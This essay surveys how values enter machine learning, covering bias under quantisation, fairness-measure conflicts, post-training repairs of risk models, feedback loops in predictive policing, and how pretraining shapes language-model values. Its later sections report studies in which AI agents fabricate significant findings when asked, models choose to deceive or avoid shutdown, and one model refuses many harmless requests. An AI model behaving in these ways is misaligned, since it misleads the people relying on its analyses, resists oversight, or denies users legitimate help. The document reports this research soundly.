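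Overall averages can also hide changes in stereotyping. With one form of quantisation, Wu and colleagues found that a model's preference for stereotyped answers rose by about 6 percentage points on sentences about men and fell by about 4 on sentences about women, while the overall score barely changed. The effect on bias also depends on the compression method. *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) measured the gap between groups in how often a Llama model gave them a favourable outcome. The gap was 6.1 before compression, 0.4 after one method and 13.8 after another, even though the second method stored the numbers more precisely. An engineer who picks a method for its speed therefore also affects how the model treats groups, and nobody can tell in which direction without measuring it.

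### Equally accurate models that disagree

Wu and colleagues found that between 22% and 35% of previously correct answers became wrong even at mild settings that barely affected the usual measures. Other answers must have changed from wrong to right to offset much of the loss. Two versions of a model can therefore have similar accuracy but differ on many individual questions.

Several models can be about equally accurate and still treat the same person differently, which researchers call model multiplicity. Suppose two models are each wrong about 100 of 1,000 students, and they share 60 of those errors. Each then has 40 errors of its own, so they make opposite predictions for 80 students. Whether those 80 get an adviser depends on which model the college happens to use, and the two models can differ simply because their training runs started from different random values. The same underdetermination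 seemed harmless when the task was reading digits, but here it affects which students get help.

The models are equally accurate, so the college needs another reason to choose between them. It could reasonably prefer the one with the smaller gap in errors between groups, or the one that staff can explain to a student. It could also reasonably average the scores of several models, or treat disagreement between them as a sign that the evidence is weak and have an adviser review those 80 files.

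Because of multiplicity, a builder may be able to make a model fairer without making it less accurate. But a builder who trains 500 models and keeps the one with the smallest gap on the test data may just have been lucky, and should check the result on fresh records. An arbitrary choice also does more harm when many institutions share it. If ten employers use different models, an applicant wrongly rejected by one could still be accepted by another, but if they all buy the same model, all ten may reject the applicant.

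### Why measures of fairness conflict

Choosing the model that treats groups more equally requires a measure of equal treatment. The best-known dispute about COMPAS, a program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, was over which measure to use, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* recounts. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS wrongly labelled Black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate for white defendants, although race was not among its inputs. The defence of COMPAS was that a Black and a white defendant with the same score were equally likely to reoffend. Both statements were true, and a little arithmetic shows how.

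In a group of *N* people, the base rate *p* is the share who reoffend. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of reoffenders the program fails to flag. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who reoffend. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-reoffenders the program flags.

1. The program correctly flags *N* × *p* × (1 − FNR) people.
2. For every correctly flagged person there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrongly flagged ones, so multiplying by this ratio gives the number of false positives.
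3. Dividing by the number of people who do not reoffend, *N* × (1 − *p*), gives the rate:

> FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. Suppose PPV is 0.7 and FNR is 0.3 for two groups of 1,000 people each:

| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 20% |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 200 |
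| Correctly flagged | 350 | 140 |
| Wrongly flagged | 150 | 60 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 7.5% |

Flagged people in both groups have a 70% chance of reoffending, but people who will not reoffend are four times as likely to be flagged in the first group as in the second.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines the false positive rate as the share of people *predicted* to have the trait who turn out not to have it. That quantity is 1 − PPV, which is 30% for both groups in the example, so there would have been no conflict if ProPublica had used it.

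The builder can equalise the false positive rates, but only by making another measure unequal. To bring the first group's rate down to 7.5% while 70% of the people flagged still reoffend, the program would have to miss 82.5% of that group's reoffenders instead of 30%. Alternatively, it could flag 30% of the non-reoffenders in the second group and still miss 30% of its reoffenders, but then only 37% of the people flagged there would reoffend, compared with 70% in the first group. The conflict disappears only if the base rates are equal or the predictions are perfect. Computer scientists proved versions of this, now known as the impossibility result, soon after ProPublica's article.

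A judge who works without software faces the same arithmetic. The result therefore does not show that machine learning is peculiarly unfair. It shows that when base rates differ and prediction is imperfect, someone has to decide which inequality to accept, and a better learning algorithm can shrink the conflict but not remove it. (Builders can make that decision during training or by adjusting thresholds afterwards.)

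Philosophers disagree about which measure matters. Brian Hedden argues that the only statistical condition fairness requires is calibration within groups: among people with a risk score of 70%, 70% have the outcome, whichever group they belong to. Without calibration, the same score would be different evidence about people in different groups. Lily Hu objects that an imperfect program that meets this condition for Black and white people, or for men and women, will fail it for some other group those people belong to. Boris Babic and Zoë Johnson King compare the ratio of false positives to false negatives, and treat a difference in that ratio between groups as initial evidence that the decision-maker does not care about them equally. Seth Lazar and Jake Stone call a model unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and could be improved without an unreasonable loss to others.

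Ben Green and Lily Hu also question the importance given to the theorem, arguing that calling incompatible statistics an impossibility of fairness is "mistaking the map for the territory". Their argument seems right but limited. A court could make a false flag much less harmful by responding with transport help for hearings instead of jail, and no measure computed from the scores would reflect the improvement. But a court that uses scores to detain people still has to choose a threshold, and the arithmetic will then make error rates unequal in one way or another.

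### AI analysts given one dataset and one question

AI agents now make many of the choices of method that people used to make. Because an agent can repeat an analysis hundreds of times, researchers can measure how far the conclusion depends on those choices. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) gave agents a dataset, a hypothesis and the exact quantity to estimate. The agents chose everything else, such as which variables to control for and which statistical model to fit. They were estimating effects rather than building models to sort people, but the data and target were fixed, which is supposed to leave no room for values.

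One dataset came from an earlier study in which 29 human teams asked whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found significant evidence that they do, and nine did not. The agents were similarly divided. On a question about television news and political views, their estimates ranged from negative to positive, even among the 67% of 4,946 runs that passed a check by another AI model.

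Bertran and colleagues also varied the underlying language model and the "persona", a set of instructions about how to approach the task. Both shifted the results. The share of analyses that supported the hypothesis differed by 34 to 66 percentage points, depending on the dataset, between the most sceptical persona and one that told the agent to find support by any means. Screening out faulty analyses narrowed this gap but did not close it. Telling the agent only that the hypothesis was plausible or implausible had a modest effect.

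Other experiments have produced conflicting results on how much effect a stated belief has. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, gave agents a short paragraph for or against immigration and asked them to analyse rigorously whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state. The gap between the two groups' conclusions was 72% as large as the gap between human researchers with opposing views. A smaller gap appeared even after the team shuffled the data to remove any real effect. Reviewers with doctoral-level training in statistics or related fields found no major error in most of the agents' reports.

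The evidence that newer agents are harder to steer comes mainly from *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026), which put the same immigration question to more recent models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Telling these agents to adopt an anti-immigration view changed the methods they chose but not their overall estimates or verdicts. This is encouraging, but the study did not test older models, and its procedure differed from that of Miao and colleagues, who had each agent try 100 statistical models over ten rounds and report one. That left more room for a belief to influence the result. A plainer instruction could also still change the newer agents' verdicts. When Alizadeh and colleagues asked for findings that supported the hypothesis, the share of one agent's verdicts in favour rose from 10% to 90%, while its numerical estimates barely changed.

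Models released later in the year still search for striking results when asked to. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, gave four leading agents simulated data with no real effects and asked for "one compelling, defensible finding". A sound test would report a significant effect about 5% of the time. The agents did so in 54% to 98% of runs. This is close to what the request asked for, and a human assistant might do the same. But an agent, unlike a human, can be rerun from scratch on parts of the data, which shows how much its choice of analysis depends on the result. Gunsilius and colleagues used these reruns to correct the reported significance, and false findings fell to nearly 5%.

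An agent's prior beliefs can also affect the analysis. Yang (2026), in *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, gave agents identical invented medical figures and described the exposure as alcohol, a COVID-19 vaccine or "X". The agents were most likely to conclude that the exposure caused throat cancer when it was called alcohol, and least likely when it was called a vaccine. Relying on background knowledge can be good reasoning, and a belief that alcohol is harmful is not a moral value. But the data did contain a harmful effect, and someone who wanted to know what the figures showed would have received an answer that depended partly on the label.

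Analysts can choose different methods without having different values. Two analysts may control for different variables because they disagree about causes, and more research could settle which of them is right. Values enter when someone prefers an analysis for its conclusion, or decides how much disagreement among sound analyses to tolerate before acting. Cheap AI agents make it easier to run 50 defensible analyses and publish only the one with the most convenient conclusion. They also make it easier to publish all 50, as Bertran and colleagues recommend.

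### Does the training method favour some moral theories?

These examples all concern a particular model or analysis, but Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, raises the possibility that a whole method of training limits which moral principles a system can hold. Gabriel is arguing against what he calls the "simple thesis", that engineers can first work out how to make AI follow values and then load whatever values people choose.

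Gabriel's main example is reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to maximise the total of a numerical reward. This has the same structure as act utilitarianism, the theory that the right action is the one producing the most happiness overall. Rights, by contrast, are limits on what anyone may do to a person, even for a larger total benefit, and it is hard to guarantee that a system trained to maximise a total will respect them. An agent would need still more to follow theories in the tradition of Immanuel Kant, because it would have to understand reasons and test them in hypothetical cases. Gabriel concludes that the methods engineers use may influence which values they can build in.

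A penalty in the reward discourages a violation of rights but does not prohibit it. This answers the objection that the reward can represent anything, including respect for rights. Designers need not reward happiness, and they could subtract 1,000 points whenever a hospital's system discloses a confidential record. But a system that maximises its total will still disclose a record if doing so earns 1,001 points by helping other patients. Raising the penalty only raises the number of points a disclosure must earn.

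A stronger objection is that engineers can use constrained optimisation instead of penalties. They then maximise the reward only over ways of behaving that keep violations within a fixed limit, which can be zero. This has the structure that rights require, because no amount of reward justifies exceeding the limit. Gabriel acknowledges the approach in a footnote, but objects that designers have to specify the constraints fully in advance and that training tends to satisfy them only approximately. Other methods do not strictly maximise. A "quantilizer", for example, treats a top tier of outcomes as equally acceptable, which suits theories on which people need only have enough of certain goods.

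Language models have also weakened the point about Kant. In 2020 Gabriel could write that grasping reasons lay well beyond most artificial agents, but current chatbots discuss reasons and hypothetical cases fluently. Their fluency doesn't show whether those reasons govern what they do. Gabriel's argument is therefore strongest as a claim about how difficult it is to make a system respect rights. Developers can pursue that aim with existing methods, but they have to add something to plain reward maximisation and then test whether the system still respects rights when violating them would earn more reward.

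## What can be corrected after a predictive model is trained?

Suppose a college finds, a year after buying a risk model, that the model misses many more struggling students in one group than in another. Someone who says it is too late to fix this could mean that no change to the model's scores or thresholds will help, that nothing short of retraining the model will help, or that a repair exists but costs more than the college could reasonably pay. Each claim needs different evidence and is true only in some circumstances.

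These corrections do not help the people whom the model has already misjudged. New thresholds may help next year's students, but not someone who dropped out last year without seeing an adviser. Some effects of a bad model are permanent, as are some effects of bad decisions generally. The dispute is about whether the model must keep making the same mistakes.

### Changing the thresholds

The cheapest repair is post-processing, which changes a trained model's scores or thresholds and leaves the model itself alone. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, set out the standard method. They start from a condition called equalised odds, which requires both kinds of error to be equally common in every group. A weaker condition, equal opportunity, requires only that the model find the same share of the people it ought to select. (Whether error rates are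 the right thing to equalise is a separate dispute, since measures of fairness conflict.)

The method needs a set of people whose scores, groups and outcomes are known. For each group and each possible threshold, the builder works out how many people the model would rightly and wrongly flag, then picks the thresholds that make the rates match across groups with the lowest total loss. In an invented example, a college has two groups of 200 students, half of whom will finish, and its model gives each student one of three risk scores.

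| Risk score | Group A, will not finish | Group A, will finish | Group B, will not finish | Group B, will finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 80 | 20 | 50 | 10 |
| Medium | 10 | 20 | 30 | 30 |
| Low | 10 | 60 | 20 | 60 |

If the college flags only high scores, it finds 80% of the struggling students in group A and 50% in group B. If it also flags medium scores in group B, it finds 80% in both groups, which satisfies equal opportunity. But it then flags 40% of the students in group B who would have finished, compared with 20% in group A.

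Apart from flagging everybody or nobody, no pair of plain thresholds equalises both errors here, so Hardt and colleagues decide some cases at random. In group B the college could flag every high score and a randomly chosen third of the medium ones, which finds 60% of struggling students and needlessly flags 20% of the others. In group A it could ignore the score for a random third of students and flag one in five of them at random, which gives the same two rates. With randomisation a solution always exists, as *Attainability and Optimality* (2022) confirms, but this one is unattractive because the college deliberately makes its predictions for group A worse, and 20 struggling students there lose their adviser. Hardt and colleagues acknowledge that the group with the worst predictions limits what equalised odds can achieve. They see an advantage in this, because it gives an institution that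 wants accurate decisions a reason to improve its predictions for that group.

A college could make these corrections without seeing inside the model, even if the vendor keeps its workings secret. But it does need to know which group each student belongs to, and Lin and Booth (2026), in *Fairness Constraints in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models*, point out that privacy, the law or gaps in data collection can make that information unavailable. Panero, Wit and Scutari (2026), in *The Role of Uncertainty in Assessing the Fairness of Machine Learning Models*, add that someone who treats the model as a black box cannot measure the uncertainty that came from choosing and training it, and so cannot properly estimate the risk that the corrected version is unfair. This is a difficulty for a customer, but a developer could presumably repeat the whole process, thresholds included, on resampled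 data and see how much the result varies.

Hardt and colleagues also prove that waiting until after training sometimes costs nothing. Let *R*\* be the best possible estimate, under squared error, of the chance of the outcome given everything on file, including the person's group. Then some choice of thresholds on *R*\*, with randomising where necessary, does as well as any predictor satisfying equalised odds, however its builders trained it. For a real score *R*, and a loss between 0 and 1, the extra expected loss is at most

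> 2√2 × *d*(*R*, *R*\*)

Within each combination of group and outcome, the share of people above a given threshold can differ between the two scores, and *d* is the largest such difference across all combinations and thresholds. If *d* is 0.01, correcting afterwards leads to at most about three extra errors per hundred people.

### A test on 11,000 models

Researchers nevertheless published hundreds of papers claiming to improve on post-processing, usually by altering the data before training or by adding a fairness condition to the training. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, argue that two mistakes distorted many of the comparisons. Researchers often required post-processing to make error rates exactly equal while allowing other methods to make them roughly equal, which is easier. They also compared methods that used different underlying models,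 so a method could get better results because its model predicted more accurately.

Cruz and Hardt removed both advantages. They wrote a version of post-processing that can aim for any chosen gap in error rates, and introduced "unprocessing", which takes a model trained to be fair and resets its thresholds for accuracy alone. Unprocessing shows how good the model's scores were before the fairness condition changed its decisions, and lets researchers compare all the models on equal terms. Cruz and Hardt trained 1,000 models on each of five prediction tasks from American census surveys, covering income, commuting time, health insurance, moving house and employment. Further experiments brought the total to 11,000 models on six datasets.

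On every task, the most accurate model, once post-processed, matched or beat all the others at every level of fairness, within statistical error. Before post-processing, that model's error rates on the income task differed by up to 38 percentage points between four racial groups.

Hardt helped to devise the method that performed best, but the code and detailed results are public. On three of the five census tasks, the most accurate model had come from one of the fairness methods, so the study does not show that those methods are useless. It suggests that they helped by producing better scores, perhaps because some of them used far more computing time, and that anyone with equally good scores could have set the thresholds later.

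This is strong evidence that changing a model's outputs can repair it. The evidence covers only tables of data, which are typical of public policy, not images or text. It also covers only one kind of unfairness, unequal error rates, with errors measured against the recorded outcomes.

### When the model has thrown away what the repair needs

Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2017) proved in *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* that correcting a model after training can work very badly. In their main example, half of a population has some outcome. A person's group matches the outcome 90% of the time, a test result matches it 80% of the time, and the two err independently.

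A model trained to give as few wrong verdicts as possible will use only a person's group, because when the group and the test result disagree, the group is more likely to be right. The model flags everybody in one group and nobody in the other. Anyone correcting it later has only these verdicts to work with, and they are identical for everyone in a group. The only way to equalise the error rates is then to treat everyone alike, which gives the right verdict half the time. A model trained under equalised odds from the start would have used the test result and been right 80% of the time in both groups.

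This seems to contradict Cruz and Hardt, but the difference lies in what the model reports. Had the same builder trained with squared error, the model would have produced four probabilities:

| | Positive test | Negative test |
|---|---|---|
| Higher-risk group | 97% | 69% |
| Lower-risk group | 31% | 3% |

Thresholds of 80% for the higher-risk group and 20% for the lower-risk group flag exactly the people with a positive test. Post-processing then recovers the best fair predictor, as Hardt and colleagues' theorem implies. The correction failed in the original example because the model had discarded the test result before the correction was applied. Cruz and Hardt suggest that such cases did not arise in their data because modern methods produce nearly the best possible scores on this kind of tabular data.

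Woodworth and colleagues show that later correction can fail in the same way even with squared error if the builder restricts the family of models too tightly, for instance by requiring the model to use very few features. If the model can use only one feature, training will select group membership. A hospital or court that insists on a very short checklist could run into this problem. Adjusting the outputs will not help in such cases, so the builder has to train the model again. Retraining may take only an afternoon, because the old records are good enough to reuse.

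### Two worlds with the same records

All of these results assume that the recorded outcome is true. The problem is much harder when the record may be wrong. Suppose police records list 40 drug offenders in one district and 80 in another of the same size. The following two situations could each produce those numbers.

| | District A | District B |
|---|---|---|
| Residents | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Offenders on record | 40 | 80 |
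| World 1: share of offenders on record | 20% | 20% |
| World 1: actual offenders | 200 | 400 |
| World 2: share of offenders on record | 20% | 40% |
| World 2: actual offenders | 200 | 200 |

In World 1 district B has twice as much drug crime. In World 2 the districts are the same and the police simply catch a larger share of offenders in B. Assume that everything else on file is identical too. The central argument for the view that some faults are beyond correction then runs as follows:

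1. A correction computed from the records alone depends only on the records.
2. The records are the same in both worlds, so the correction is the same in both.
3. The right correction differs. In World 1 the relative rates need no change, while in World 2 district B's rate should come down by half compared with A's.
4. Any correction computed from the records alone is therefore wrong in at least one world.

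The argument also applies to retraining. A different loss function, a fairness condition or a more powerful method would still use the same columns, and more records from the same police force would not help either. Requiring equal predicted rates for the two districts would give the right answer in World 2, but only because whoever imposed the requirement had in effect assumed World 2. In the earlier notation for measurement error, the data determine the sum E[*h* | *x*] + E[*e* | *x*], and no calculation on that sum can show how much of it is error.

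Hardt and colleagues give a related example in which even perfectly accurate outcomes don't show whether a score profiles people by group. In one scenario, a lender's best score combines an applicant's financial conduct with the applicant's group or a proxy for it, such as the language spoken at home. In the other, the score is simply wealth, which predicts repayment directly and happens to differ between groups. Only the first score obviously looks like profiling. But Hardt and colleagues choose the numbers so that score, group and outcome are related in the same way in both scenarios, so no test based on those three quantities can tell the scenarios apart. Seeing the individual features doesn't help unless someone knows what they mean.

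People know something about how the police work, and one world is usually more plausible than the other. But a correction made on these grounds relies on that knowledge rather than on the records, so the people who make it should state their assumptions.

The argument also depends less on timing than it appears to. A builder who has only these records cannot tell World 1 from World 2 before training either. Early attention helps only if it leads someone to gather other evidence, which people can also do after training. Suppose a survey finds that police records include 20% of offenders in A and 40% in B. Anyone with the old model can then multiply its scores by 5 for A and by 2.5 for B, without retraining. If the recorded share also varies within a district, say because officers mostly stop young men, one multiplier for the whole district will not be enough. The builder would probably need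 better labels for individuals and a new model trained on them.

### Fair on paper

A similar problem arises when people are missing from the records, because equalising error rates across groups in the records can leave them unequal among the people the model is used on. Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*, prove that under certain conditions the remaining unfairness falls on the same group that the earlier decisions harmed.

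Suppose a lender has two groups of applicants, each including 100 people who would repay, 50 with high credit scores and 50 with medium ones. In the past, the lender approved all 100 in group A, but in group B it approved all 50 with high scores and only 10 with medium scores. It now plans to lend only to people with high scores. This policy would accept half of the reliable applicants in each group. But the lender's records contain only people who got loans, and among the reliable borrowers in those records, the policy accepts 50 out of 100 in group A (50%) and 50 out of 60 in group B (83%), so it seems to favour group B. If the lender tries to correct this by lowering group B's rate to 50%, it will turn away 20 reliable people with high scores and accept only 30 of the 100 reliable applicants in group B, compared with 50 in group A.

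Kallus and Zhou tested the effect using records of New York's stop-and-frisk policy, under which police stopped and searched people in the street. They trained a model to predict whether a search for a weapon would find nothing, and adjusted it so that it would wrongly pick out 11% of innocent people in each of five racial and ethnic groups. When they estimated the results for the city's whole population, the figure was still 11% for non-Hispanic white people, but 14% for Black people, 15% for Black Hispanic people, 16% for a mixed "other" category and 20% for white Hispanic people.

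These are estimates, because nobody knows what the police would have found on people they never stopped. Kallus and Zhou weighted each stop so that the records matched the city's population by precinct and race. They assumed that, within each precinct and racial group, the people stopped were otherwise similar to those not stopped. This assumption is doubtful because officers usually have some reason for stopping one person rather than another.

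The same weighting can correct the problem without retraining the model if the institution has kept the right information. A lender that stored its refused applications can see that it approved one in five of the medium scorers in group B, so each of the 10 should count as five people. The weighted count is then 50 out of 100 in both groups, and the lender can keep its thresholds. As with the child-welfare hotline, the correction fails if past decisions drew on information outside the file, or if the lender never approved some kinds of applicant.

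### Predictions that produce their own evidence

In these examples, the records were complete before the model was trained. Many systems, though, keep learning from data that their own predictions helped to create. In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) ran the published algorithm of PredPol, a company whose software directed American police patrols, on drug crimes recorded by the police in Oakland, California. Two areas with mostly non-white and low-income residents had about 200 times as many drug arrests as other parts of the city, but estimates based on a national health survey suggested that drug use was spread fairly evenly. The algorithm would have directed police towards Black residents at about twice the rate for white residents, although the estimated rates of drug use were roughly equal.

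Lum and Isaac then simulated what would happen if patrols found 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them and those crimes went into the next day's data. The algorithm predicted with increasing confidence that crime was concentrated in the places it had already targeted. The Markup (2021) cautions that the study did not involve PredPol's actual predictions. According to Lum's own summary, HRDAG's *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias* (2016), the comparison also assumes that people commit drug offences where they live. Still, outside evidence like the health survey can distinguish World 1 from World 2, and the survey pointed to something like World 2.

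Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, explain why the process runs away. Let *x* be the share of patrols that go to area A, and let λ_A and λ_B be the chances that a patrol finds a crime in each area. The police divide their patrols in proportion to the crimes on record. The division can settle down only when new records arrive in the same proportions as the old ones:

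> *x* = *x*λ_A / (*x*λ_A + (1 − *x*)λ_B)

If the two crime rates differ, this equation has only two solutions, *x* = 0 and *x* = 1, and the system sends more and more patrols to the area with the higher rate. With rates of 10% and 11%, every patrol eventually goes to the second area. If the rates are equal, any value of *x* is a solution. The patrols then settle into a division that depends on chance and the system's initial records, and does not reflect the equal crime rates. Adding crimes that residents report weakens the effect but does not remove it.

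Retraining makes this problem worse, because each round of training adds records that the last round's predictions distorted. Fortunately there is a simple repair. When a patrol finds a crime in area A, the police add it to the training data with probability 1 − *x*, and when a patrol finds one in area B, they add it with probability *x*. If 90% of patrols go to A, they throw away 90% of the crimes found there and 10% of those found in B. New records then arrive in the ratio

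> *x*(1 − *x*)λ_A : (1 − *x*)*x*λ_B = λ_A : λ_B

which is the true ratio of crime rates. This works without touching the software. In simulations using data from Oakland's two busiest areas, patrols divided by the true rates would have sent 56.7% to the busiest. PredPol's own predictions swung wildly from run to run, while with the repair they stayed around the right figure, though they were still noisy.

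The repair assumes that patrols are equally good at finding crime in both areas. If officers find twice as large a share of the crime in B as in A, the filtered data will show twice as much crime in B even when the two areas have the same amount. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that real crime reports are uneven and that the method may then fail. Correcting for where the patrols went therefore removes the distortion due to feedback, but the problem of the two worlds remains.

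### Why late changes are hard to make

A repair can be technically easy and still not happen. In a 1980 book, the technology scholar David Collingridge described the problem now called the Collingridge dilemma. "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen", he wrote, as quoted in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012). By the time the need is obvious, change has become slow and expensive. His example was the car, whose design and use would have been easy to change in 1908, when nobody could have predicted the air pollution. Change becomes harder partly because other technologies come to depend on the one that needs changing. *Social Control of Technological Risks* adds that groups with an interest in keeping a technology form around it.

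Gabriel and Ghazavi also warn about path dependencies. They repeat Langdon Winner's account of how the low bridges that Robert Moses built in New York limited public transport from poorer, mostly non-white districts to richer areas. The comparison with physical structures can mislead, because a threshold is only a number in a file and is easier to change than a bridge. But the arrangements around a model can be harder to change than the model itself. An institution that has used a score for years may have written it into its budget, trained its staff to rely on it and signed a contract that leaves the design to the vendor, as the Ontario college did.

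According to Croy (1996) in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, Collingridge recommended choices that are easy to correct, meaning that people can discover mistakes quickly and cheaply and fix them at little expense. Croy objects that this flexibility costs money, and that nobody can judge how much of it is worth paying for without some idea of what might go wrong. He also argues that predictions improve gradually, so we don't have to choose between knowing nothing early and knowing everything too late. Both points seem right, and machine learning is now old enough for builders to foresee many of its common faults.

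Discovering the fault in the American hospital software that used cost as a proxy for need took researchers with rare access to the data. Changing the target afterwards was comparatively easy. The dilemma usually emphasises the difficulty of changing a system once it is in use, but this case suggests that hidden systems may be harder to correct than rigid ones.

Genus and Stirling note in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that Collingridge also advised people to keep their options open. For a predictive model, this means that builders should keep probabilities as well as final decisions, details of the people they turned away, and a log of where earlier predictions sent the police or the advisers. Each of these records makes possible one of the repairs described here. But together they form a store of sensitive information about people, including some who never received anything from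 the institution, and any harm from keeping it may fall on people outside the institution.

### Collecting better labels and training again

Anyone dissatisfied with a model can often fix the problem by collecting better labels and training a new one. New labels can show which of two possible situations is the real one, and a new model can use features that the old one discarded. The claim that a model's effects are beyond repair is therefore false as a general rule if replacing the model counts as correcting it. Under a narrower definition that excludes replacement, the claim is true in more cases but matters much less.

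Retraining a model on new labels means making the original choices again. Someone must decide which outcome the new labels should record, whom to include in the data, and how much accuracy to give up for the sake of one group. They will know more than the first builders did, because they have seen how the first model went wrong. But they could still choose badly for the same reasons, such as the convenience of using a column already in the database.

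Better labels may also be unavailable or slow to arrive. A lender that discarded its refused applications cannot find out which of those applicants would have repaid. It could start approving some applicants at random, but it would have to wait for those loans to fall due and decide whether to keep using the old model in the meantime.

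## What can be corrected after a language model is pretrained?

A college can often retrain its risk model at little expense, but retraining is much more expensive for a company that dislikes what its language model learned from the web. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) used about 20,000 hours of high-end chip time on each research model in *Alignment Pretraining*, and those models are small by commercial standards. Developers therefore usually keep the pretrained model and try to change its behaviour in post-training.

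A formula helps to show how far this can work. Reinforcement learning from human feedback rewards some answers over others and penalises drifting from the starting model. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, give the exact solution to that problem. For any two answers A and B, it implies that

> odds of A over B after training = odds before training × e^(β(*r*(A) − *r*(B)))

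where *r* is the reward model's score, and β is larger when the penalty for drifting is weaker. Suppose two models must choose between "freedom" and "love" as the greatest thing in the world. Before training, the first answers "freedom" 80% of the time and the second 20%. If the reward scores the two words equally, nothing changes. If β is 1 and "love" scores two points higher, the first model still answers "freedom" 35% of the time and the second only 3%. If "love" scores eight points higher, both models almost always answer "love".

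The first model's odds of answering "freedom" are 16 times the second's in every case. Post-training can therefore leave the odds ratio from pretraining unchanged while making the difference in the models' answers too small to notice. Real training only approximates this solution, but the formula suggests that differences survive mainly where the reward does not clearly favour one answer.

### Reward models with inherited values

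The example assumes that both models learn from the same reward. But developers usually build a reward model by training a language model further, so the reward model may carry over values from that language model. Christian and colleagues compared ten leading reward models, some built on Meta's Llama and others on Google's Gemma. They used 54 variants of questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and recorded the score each model gave to every possible one-word answer. Llama-based models gave relatively high scores to words about freedom and achievement, and Gemma-based models to words about love and friendship. The ten top-scoring words for Gemma-based models included an average of five about relationships and none about achievement or freedom. For Llama-based models, the averages were 3.7 about relationships and 2.3 about achievement or freedom.

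The researchers then trained their own reward models on Llama and Gemma, using identical preference data and settings. In a run with about 77,000 preferences, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then persisted. Mitigating it took roughly 100,000 comparisons. Even after that many, reward models built on Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, still differed from the Llama and Gemma ones.

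Christian and colleagues conclude that preference training cannot easily overcome these biases. Their results support this for Qwen, but less clearly for Llama and Gemma, since one of the public datasets they used contains about 850,000 preferences. Meta and Google had already post-trained the Llama and Gemma models they started from, but the same difference appeared in the versions without post-training, so it probably began in pretraining. Preferring "freedom" to "love" is hardly a moral fault, but a developer who picks a base model for its performance also picks some of its values.

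### What models learn from text about AI

People have written a lot about machines that deceive their makers or refuse to be switched off, and much of it ends up in training data. Tice and colleagues tested whether such text affects how models behave. They trained four models, each with 6.9 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), on about 550 billion tokens (fragments of text). Two of the models also received synthetic documents about AI, which made up about 1% of their training text. The researchers then addressed each model as an AI assistant and gave it thousands of scenarios, each with two options, one of which was misaligned, such as deceiving people or avoiding shutdown.

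| Training text | Misaligned choices on topics the synthetic documents covered | Misaligned choices on other topics |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text without most discussion of AI | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus documents about AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus documents about AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

All four models then went through the same post-training, with 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 preference pairs. When told to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text still chose the misaligned option 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model whose training data included text about well-behaved AI.

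This is good evidence that pretraining can affect later conduct, but it doesn't show that post-training was powerless. The safety examples in post-training mostly concerned toxic content and dangerous requests, while the test concerned deception and the pursuit of power. After post-training, the model pretrained on text about badly behaved AI chose the misaligned option less often than the one pretrained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that exposure to bad conduct in pretraining may make that conduct easier for post-training to target.

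Researchers disagree about how early such text has to appear. Tice and colleagues added the good documents either throughout base-model training or only in its last 1%, and found nearly the same rate of misaligned choices after post-training (13.2% and 15.2%, respectively). By contrast, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, found an advantage in starting early. They inserted short first-person comments, based on a written set of principles, into about a tenth of their training documents. A model with 3 billion parameters trained on these comments from the beginning chose the risky option in moral dilemmas 19 percentage points less often than one trained on them only near the end. For a smaller model the difference was about 4 points.

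The two groups' results may differ because late text is enough to teach the conduct it describes, while early text helps more with dilemmas unlike those in the text. But the groups also used different documents and tests. Minder and colleagues go too far in concluding that post-training cannot install values missing from pretraining. They tested supervised training on 300,000 short conversations, with no reinforcement learning, and the advantage in moral dilemmas appeared only when those conversations matched the style of the earlier comments.

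Minder and colleagues also tested SafeLM, whose developers had filtered harmful web text and rewritten some of it in a safer form. SafeLM refused 33.2% of harmless requests, but only 17.3% after the researchers replaced its post-training with their own. It also became less resistant to harmful requests. Much of its excessive caution therefore came from post-training and was easy to reduce.

### How far later training reaches

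The stages of post-training do not affect a model's values equally. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) followed four Llama and Qwen models through post-training, asking them 550 questions on subjects such as immigration and abortion. The first stage, supervised fine-tuning, trains a model to reproduce example answers. When the researchers used WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, one Llama model's share of neutral answers on immigration rose by 38 percentage points, and nearly all of that rise came in the first 9% of training. When they used Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions, the same model became more supportive of immigration. The developers of these datasets mainly wanted to teach models to follow instructions, but about 72% of the relevant answers in WildChat were neutral and 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive.

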